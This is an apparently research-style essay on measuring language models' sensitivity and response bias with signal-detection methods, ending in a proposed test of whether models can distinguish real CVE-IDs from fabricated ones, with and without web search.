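Training on the correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but reversed them on chat messages. The model still had information about the chats, because probes trained on them scored 1.32 after this training, compared with 1.42 before. It had learned to use features that distinguish AI news from human news, and in chat messages those features indicate the opposite label. A probe trained on news in the original base model predicted the new answers to individual chats with a rank correlation of 0.68. After training on random labels, the correlation was 0.04.

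A few correct examples can make a model use information it already has, but they can also teach it a rule that fails on other material. The experiment doesn't show that OLMo 2's official post-training lowered its sensitivity in the same way. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the drop in sensitivity.

### A stated share of AI texts

In the prompts that stated how common AI texts were, Laubrock gave the share as 20%, 50% or 80%. An ideal observer adds this information to the evidence from the text:

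ln(odds of AI) = ln(stated odds) + ln(evidence ratio)

Going from 20% to 80% changes only the stated odds, so the left-hand side should rise by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text, whatever the observer's sensitivity.

| Model | Shift in base model | Shift in post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
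| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.17 | 1.21 |

Every post-trained model except OLMo 3 overreacted. An ideal observer would multiply the odds of "AI" by 16. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B multiplied them by about 42,000, or by about 270 when the sentence gave the human share first. The post-trained models' factors also varied quite a lot from text to text, whereas an ideal observer would use the same factor for every text.

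Post-trained models overreacted to the stated share partly because their preferences were more extreme in general. Relative to how much their preferences varied between texts, the stated share shifted them only somewhat more than it shifted the base models. Even the sentence stating a 50% share, which favours neither answer, changed the criterion by 0.42 on average compared with no sentence.

### What probes can and can't prove

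A probe can find information that the model never uses. In Laubrock's study, the model may not even have worked out that information for itself, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe's. The probes therefore show that the internal states preserved clues already present in the wording. The copying and training experiments are better evidence about how the model used those clues in its answers.

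Other researchers have compared probes with predictions that don't require access to the model's internals. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. Adding the model's internal state to features of the question improved predictions of whether it would answer correctly by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The internal state was more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, adding 7 points for Qwen3 and 16 for Gemma 2 2B. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the failures of five other models on the same item predicted a model's failure with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model itself. Much of what that probe detected was probably that some items are hard for every model.

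Other researchers can't fully repeat the authorship tests, because the students haven't been asked for permission to publish their messages, the newspaper texts are confidential and the textbook summaries are under copyright. The newspaper segments also come from only 14 articles. The negated statements are public, and Laubrock provides code to rerun the tests that use them. All the models he tested are fairly small, and the reversed answers may be weaker or absent in larger ones. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it.

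The clues to authorship are in the text, whereas a model has to remember whether a CVE-ID exists. Laubrock's closest comparison to CVE-IDs is a set of true and false statements on diverse facts, because judging them also depends on memory. The gap between probes and answers was much smaller for those statements. Excluding the two Gemma models, the base models' answers had a d′ of 1.4 to 1.9, and the probes' d′ was only 0.3 to 0.5 higher. If the gap were similar for CVE-IDs, a model whose answers had a d′ of zero could have only a little information that its answers didn't use.

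### Names that a model knows

Studies of names come closer to the CVE question. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if a Gemma 2 model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found internal features that distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, songs and cities, and the "unknown" feature responded to slightly altered names such as "20 Angry Men". But when they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, so its criterion for answering "Yes" was very lenient.

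*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe perfectly separated questions about 50 real things from questions about 50 invented ones, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Pushing its internal state in a direction that detected fakes lowered this only to about 40%. However, many of the names, such as "Norlandia", sound invented. A measure of the name's input representation, before any processing by the model, already told real from invented with 83% accuracy.

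Models can also use such information in their answers. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked a model whether things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words. The average probability of "real" was 0.94 higher for real things than for their invented counterparts. One method of training the model on false facts reduced this difference to 0.62. The difference alone doesn't show which probability changed, but the probability for real things stayed at about 0.95, so the model had become more likely to call invented things real.

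Probes that separate real names from fabricated ones may rely partly on how the names look, not only on the model's memory of them. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), probes separated the two with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but a classifier that used only short sequences of letters reached 0.79. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, statistics of the model's internal activity separated familiar real names from unfamiliar real ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. For unfamiliar real names against fabricated ones, the AUC was only 0.70 to 0.82, and the spelling and plausibility of the names could account for all of that separation.

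That last comparison is the closest to the 2024 CVE test, because ChatGPT could describe almost none of the real vulnerabilities in the sample. An ID also offers fewer clues than a name. A model may well have an internal signal for an ID as famous as CVE-2021-44228, the Log4j flaw, but these studies give little reason to expect one for an obscure ID.

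## How to test whether a model can tell real CVE-IDs from fake ones

A model may recognise famous CVE-IDs but not obscure ones, and finding out requires a test that separates sensitivity from every kind of response bias. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* presents such a test, a question set called FLIPACT that measures whether a model can judge when using a tool is warranted, and applies it to 44 open-weight models. Much of its design would also work for CVE-IDs.

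### Controls from a test about tools

Each FLIPACT question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a particular tool is wise. Many questions come in groups of four that pair each of two opposite tools with each of two opposite problems. All four require the same knowledge about the tools, so a model can get them all right only by considering the state of the room.

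A rule calculates each answer. Let v be the state of the room, with 0 as normal, and let t be the change the tool makes. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to normal it leaves the room:

evidence = |v| − |v + t|

The right answer is yes if this is above zero.

| | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | +2, yes | −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | −2, no | +3, yes |

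The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (evidence − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the model answers yes half the time. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same slope (0.58 and 0.57), but their criteria are 0.14 and 2.68. When the evidence is +2, the fitted curves give a yes-rate of 75% for Qwen3-32B and 40% for Qwen3.5-27B.

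Accuracy can completely hide such a difference. The paper's clearest example comes from When2Call, an existing benchmark in which a model decides whether to call a software tool. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each of the two kinds of item. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and c.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | c | Calls the tool when it should | Calls the tool when it shouldn't |
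|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | 0.65 | +0.76 | 40% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.64 | −0.64 | 86% | 58% |

Both models have a d′ of about 1, but they make opposite mistakes, so the first should call the tool more often and the second less often.

A model's sensitivity (d′) on FLIPACT predicted its d′ on three of four other benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.7, but its criterion (c) did not reliably predict its c on any of them. A model that is cautious about tools may therefore be lenient about CVE-IDs, so its criterion must be measured on CVE-IDs.

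### A preference for the word "no"

Most models seemed reluctant to approve of using the tools. To see whether they were cautious about the tools or just liked the word "no", the researchers also reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. A cautious model should now say yes more often, while a model that prefers the word "no" should keep saying no. If τ₁ is the criterion with the original wording and τ₂ the criterion with reversed wording, both expressed as readiness to use the tool, then:

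caution = (τ₁ + τ₂)/2

preference for "no" = (τ₁ − τ₂)/2

Sixteen models answered both versions. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered "no" to both. Qwen3.5-9B had a τ₁ of 3.37, which splits into 0.32 for caution and 3.04 for its preference for "no". The other twelve models were still cautious after correction for this preference.

Answers to reversed questions are easy to misread. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal texts, and its published counts suggest that four of them leaned towards "yes" in English. The paper concluded instead that the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether it agreed with each of 3,394 statements, it said "yes" 2,279 times. A consistent model would then say "no" 2,279 times when asked whether it disagreed, but Llama said "no" only 1,390 times.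 Mistral, Gemma and the larger Llama model also said "yes" too often, while GPT-4o was almost consistent. Braun found an increase in "no" because he compared the "no" answers to the disagreement question, which meant accepting the statement, with how often each model had rejected the statement in a neutral question.

Even a correct comparison of two wordings can miss a bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas, varying the wording, option order and labels. On a scale from −1 to +1, reversing the question changed GPT-5.6-Luna's answers by only −0.08 when it didn't reason first. But when the answers were labelled A and B instead of yes and no, the same model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42. In the yes/no version, a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled out this preference.

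A CVE test doesn't need to identify each of these biases. A preference for a particular word or for affirming moves the verdict towards "real" under one wording and towards "fake" under the other, so averaging the two criteria largely removes it. Swapping the order of the options largely removes a preference for one position in the same way.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

The FLIPACT researchers also tried to move the criterion without changing sensitivity. They first tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it answers. On When2Call, steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's tool-call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered c from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by three points. However, the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why d′ changed little.

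They got better evidence by training four models to imitate their own steered versions on half of the FLIPACT questions and testing them on the other half. All four became more inclined to say yes, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity. The results ruled out all but a small change in sensitivity for two of the models, but not for the other two. Reversed questions showed that most of the shift on FLIPACT was towards the word "yes", but the models also became slightly more inclined to act on two benchmarks without yes/no answers.

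A CVE test needs more than d′, as one result from this training shows. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.01. Judged by d′ alone, the model would have seemed to improve a lot, but d′ changed because the criterion moved and the model's evidence had unequal variances.

### Choosing the IDs

The CVE test needs several groups of IDs.

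| IDs | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Well-known real IDs | Signal, analysed separately |
| Obscure real IDs | Signal, analysed separately |
| Unassigned IDs | Noise, one matched to each real ID |
| Reserved and rejected IDs | Reported separately, since neither answer is clearly right |
| Real IDs published after the model's training | Check for unintended clues |

To match a fake to a real ID, the tester picks an unassigned number from the same year, as close to the real one as possible. Without matching, a model could score above chance just by knowing which years have the most vulnerabilities or how high the numbers run. Abdullah and colleagues checked their fakes only against the NVD. In a new test, the tester should also check the CVE Program's records, and check again on the day of the test in case an authority has since assigned the number.

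Matching fake IDs to real ones may be difficult where authorities have used nearly all the numbers. The tester should therefore train a simple classifier on the year and digits alone and confirm that it can't separate real IDs from fakes. FLIPACT did this with the wording of its questions and got an AUC of 0.498, which is chance. IDs from after the model's training provide a second check. A model without web access can't have seen them, so if it separates them from fakes of the same year, the numbers must contain a clue.

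The tester should decide which IDs are well known before seeing any answers, for instance by counting the web pages that mention each one. Rejected IDs need their own group because a model may correctly remember a record that somebody later withdrew. The fake IDs also have to be new. Abdullah and colleagues printed CVE-2021-6365 and four other fake IDs as examples, so a model trained since then may have read that they are fake.

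A test could also use fake IDs that models have invented themselves. These might be harder to recognise as fake than random numbers, because they are sequences of digits that are likely under the model. Abdullah and colleagues got 90 such IDs when they gave ChatGPT the 100 advisories it had written from fake IDs and asked for the matching CVE-IDs. The other ten answers were real IDs. Invented IDs should be analysed separately from random ones, because Cacioli got very different results from models' own errors and from random wrong answers.

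### Asking in four ways

Each question should go into a new conversation, with web search off and the exact model version recorded. The prompt should mention that half of the IDs are fake, because calling almost every ID real would be reasonable if fakes were rare. Models may overreact to this information, as Laubrock found, but that would mainly affect the criterion.

The first format uses two wordings of a yes/no question, "Does this ID belong to a published vulnerability?" and "Did somebody make this ID up?" The results below are for a hypothetical model.

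| Question | Real IDs: "yes" | Fake IDs: "yes" | d′ | c for answering "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | 90% | 80% | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Is it made up? | 60% | 75% | 0.4 | +0.5 |

Judging by the first question alone, the model seems very ready to believe that an ID is real. But the two criteria average only −0.3, so most of that apparent leniency was a preference for saying yes. The model's sensitivity is the same in both rows.

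In the second format, the model gives the probability, from 0 to 100, that the ID is real. These ratings provide the points for an ROC curve and avoid some of the bias of yes/no answers. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models supported 74.5% of a set of value statements in graded ratings but only 60.7% in yes/no answers. Ratings fail if the model gives nearly every ID the same number, which is a risk with a model that labels every ID real.

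The third format, forced choice, avoids that problem by pairing each real ID with its matched fake. A model with a d′ of only 0.5 should pick the real ID in 64% of pairs, by the formula Φ(d′/√2), even if its criterion is as lenient as the CVE rater's.

Each pair should appear in both orders, because a preference for one position lowers the score. Suppose a model chooses the first ID in 90% of pairs when that one is real, and in 70% when it is fake. It is right 60% of the time, which by the formula above corresponds to a d′ of 0.36. Treating "first" as a yes allows for the preference:

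d′ = [z(90%) − z(70%)]/√2 = 0.54

Pallier, in *computing discriminability a d and bias with r*, gives code that applies the same division by √2.

In the fourth format, the model writes an advisory or answers "unknown", an option the original prompt did not offer. Counting an advisory as a yes and "unknown" as a no gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for how the model behaves when someone simply asks about a vulnerability. The tester should also compare each advisory for a real ID with the true record, because an advisory is useful only if it is correct.

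### Several raters and genuine advisories

The first three formats don't need human raters, and sorting the free replies into advisories and "unknown" is also easy to automate. Huang had models state moral decisions in free text and used other models to identify which decision each text expressed. Two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the texts that both scored.

Human raters are still needed to test a separate question, whether readers believe the advisories. At least three raters should judge each text, without knowing where it came from or how the others judged it. They should see a random mixture of genuine advisories, texts written from real IDs and texts written from fake ones, all with the same fields. The tester should remove the IDs, so that raters can't look them up, and the publication dates, since many genuine records have a date years after the year in their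 ID.

Comparing genuine advisories with the model's texts would show whether readers can detect invented content. Comparing the model's texts for real IDs with its texts for fake ones would show whether readers can tell from the model's writing which IDs are real. Readers' ratings should use a scale from 1 to 6 rather than two labels, for the same reason as the model's own ratings.

### How many IDs the test needs

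For each model and each group of IDs, the analysis should report d′ and c with the log-linear correction, the AUC from the ratings, and the share of forced-choice answers that are correct. In the AUC, a real and a fake ID with the same rating count as half.

The analyst should estimate uncertainty by resampling matched pairs of IDs. Each time, the analyst randomly draws as many pairs as the test contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates every measure. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure is its 95% interval. All answers about an ID stay together, because asking about it ten times doesn't produce ten independent observations. If answers about the same ID have a correlation of 0.8, asking about 100 IDs ten times each gives only as much information as asking about 122 IDs once. For this reason, Huang based the intervals on at most 18 dilemmas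 despite making 1.35 million requests. For the human ratings, the analyst should also resample the raters.

The standard error of d′ determines how many IDs are necessary. For an 80% chance of detecting a given d′ at the usual 5% level, d′ must be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). With n IDs of each kind, this gives:

n = 2.8² × V/d′²

Here V is n times the variance of d′, calculated with the same formula as for the CVE rater. For a d′ of 0.5 and a c of 0, V is 3.2 and n is about 100. With the same d′ and the rater's criterion of −1.82, V is 12.7 and n is about 400. Testing the difference between the raw rates instead of d′ gives an n of about 380. The forced-choice column comes from testing the share of correct answers against 50%, with one answer per pair.

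| True d′ | IDs of each kind, c = 0 | IDs of each kind, c = −1.82 | Forced-choice pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 620 | 2,300 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 27 | 130 | 26 |

If a model is so lenient that its c is −1.82, a yes/no test with 100 real and 100 fake IDs would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.5. Forced choice is the best test for the main result because, however lenient the model is, it needs no more pairs than a yes/no test would need IDs of each kind with an unbiased model.

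A reasonable plan is to use 400 well-known IDs, 400 obscure ones and a matched fake for each. The 400 pairs in each group are enough to detect a d′ of 0.25, which corresponds to 57% correct. A negative result would also be informative, because if a model chose correctly in exactly half of the pairs, the confidence interval would run from 45% to 55%, which rules out a d′ much above 0.17.

### What the results would mean

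| Result | Most likely meaning | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No sensitivity in any format | The model has no usable memory of which IDs exist | Database lookup |
| Sensitivity in forced choice only | The model has weak evidence, which a lenient criterion or coarse ratings hide | A stricter cut-off, if finer scores are available |
| Sensitivity for well-known IDs only | The model remembers records that many pages repeat | Lookup for everything else |
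| Sensitivity when asked directly, but advisories for most fakes | The model doesn't use what it knows when it writes | Asking whether the ID exists first |

The first result would be surprising if the IDs included ones as famous as Log4j's, so the tester should check the prompts and scoring for mistakes before accepting it. With an open-weight model, a probe could also test whether the model's activations distinguish real IDs from fake ones even when its answers don't.

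The second result may also mislead, because a model shown two IDs together can compare their digits. The tester should therefore repeat the classifier check on the pairs. Even if the sensitivity is real, it may be of little practical use, because a model that picks the right ID in 64% of pairs can't reliably vet a single ID, whatever its criterion.

Studies of names suggest that the third result is the most likely, and a combined analysis would obscure it. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 for well-known IDs and 0 for obscure ones, and accepts 16% of fakes. It then accepts 84% of the well-known IDs and 16% of the obscure ones, or 50% overall. The combined d′ is 1, which is too low for the well-known IDs and too high for the obscure ones.

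With two groups, four formats and perhaps ten models, a few results will look significant by chance. The tester should name the main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

### Models that can look IDs up

Memory matters much less for the many chatbots that now search the web. With search turned on, the same IDs would test whether the model searches at all and whether it checks what it finds.

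A search for a fake ID can return records for real ones. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, noticed that when they asked about a nonexistent ID, ChatGPT's search tool often returned records with the same final digits but a different year. For example, a search for CVE-2027-30066 might return CVE-2025-30066. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) reports similar trouble in other retrieval systems, with low accuracy when models search by CVE number. It adds that a database may contain both an old and an updated version of the same record.

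Fayyazi and colleagues asked three open-weight models how an attacker could exploit each of 500 serious vulnerabilities, but gave them the description of a different vulnerability. When asked about a flaw in a WordPress email plugin, Gemma 3 27B described an attack on the WordPress publishing plugin from the wrong record. With no record, it invented a flaw in VMware's server software. The researchers conclude that models often treat the supplied text as correct.

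They didn't count how often this happened. Their measure, LEA, estimates what share of the words in an answer depends on the supplied text, and this share was about as high for wrong records as for correct ones. But a model that objected to a wrong record and explained what it was really about might also use many of the record's words. More importantly, the models received only the description from each record, which doesn't normally mention the CVE-ID, so they could have noticed the mismatch only by remembering the right vulnerability. The study therefore shows that the models lacked that memory or didn't use it, but not that they would ignore a visible mismatch. All three models are also much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026.

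A better test would supply a correct record half the time and a wrong one the other half. The model scores a hit when it uses a correct record and a false alarm when it uses a wrong one. The test should include correct records because models also make mistakes with retrieved material of reasonable quality. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), an improved retrieval system still answered an average of 130 of 466 questions wrong in one set.

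Half of the records should show their own CVE-ID and half should not. When the ID is visible, the model only has to compare two strings of digits, so d′ should be very high. A low d′ there would be a serious failure but easy to fix, since a few lines of code can reject any record whose ID doesn't match. When the ID is hidden, d′ depends on the model's memory and should be close to its value without search.

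Matching the ID would not have caught the fabricated SQLite records, which had the right ID and came from the official catalogue. The tester could cover such cases by adding genuine and fabricated advisories that all have valid IDs, and giving the model the source code. The fabricated advisories would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might answer from data showing that MITRE rejected them.
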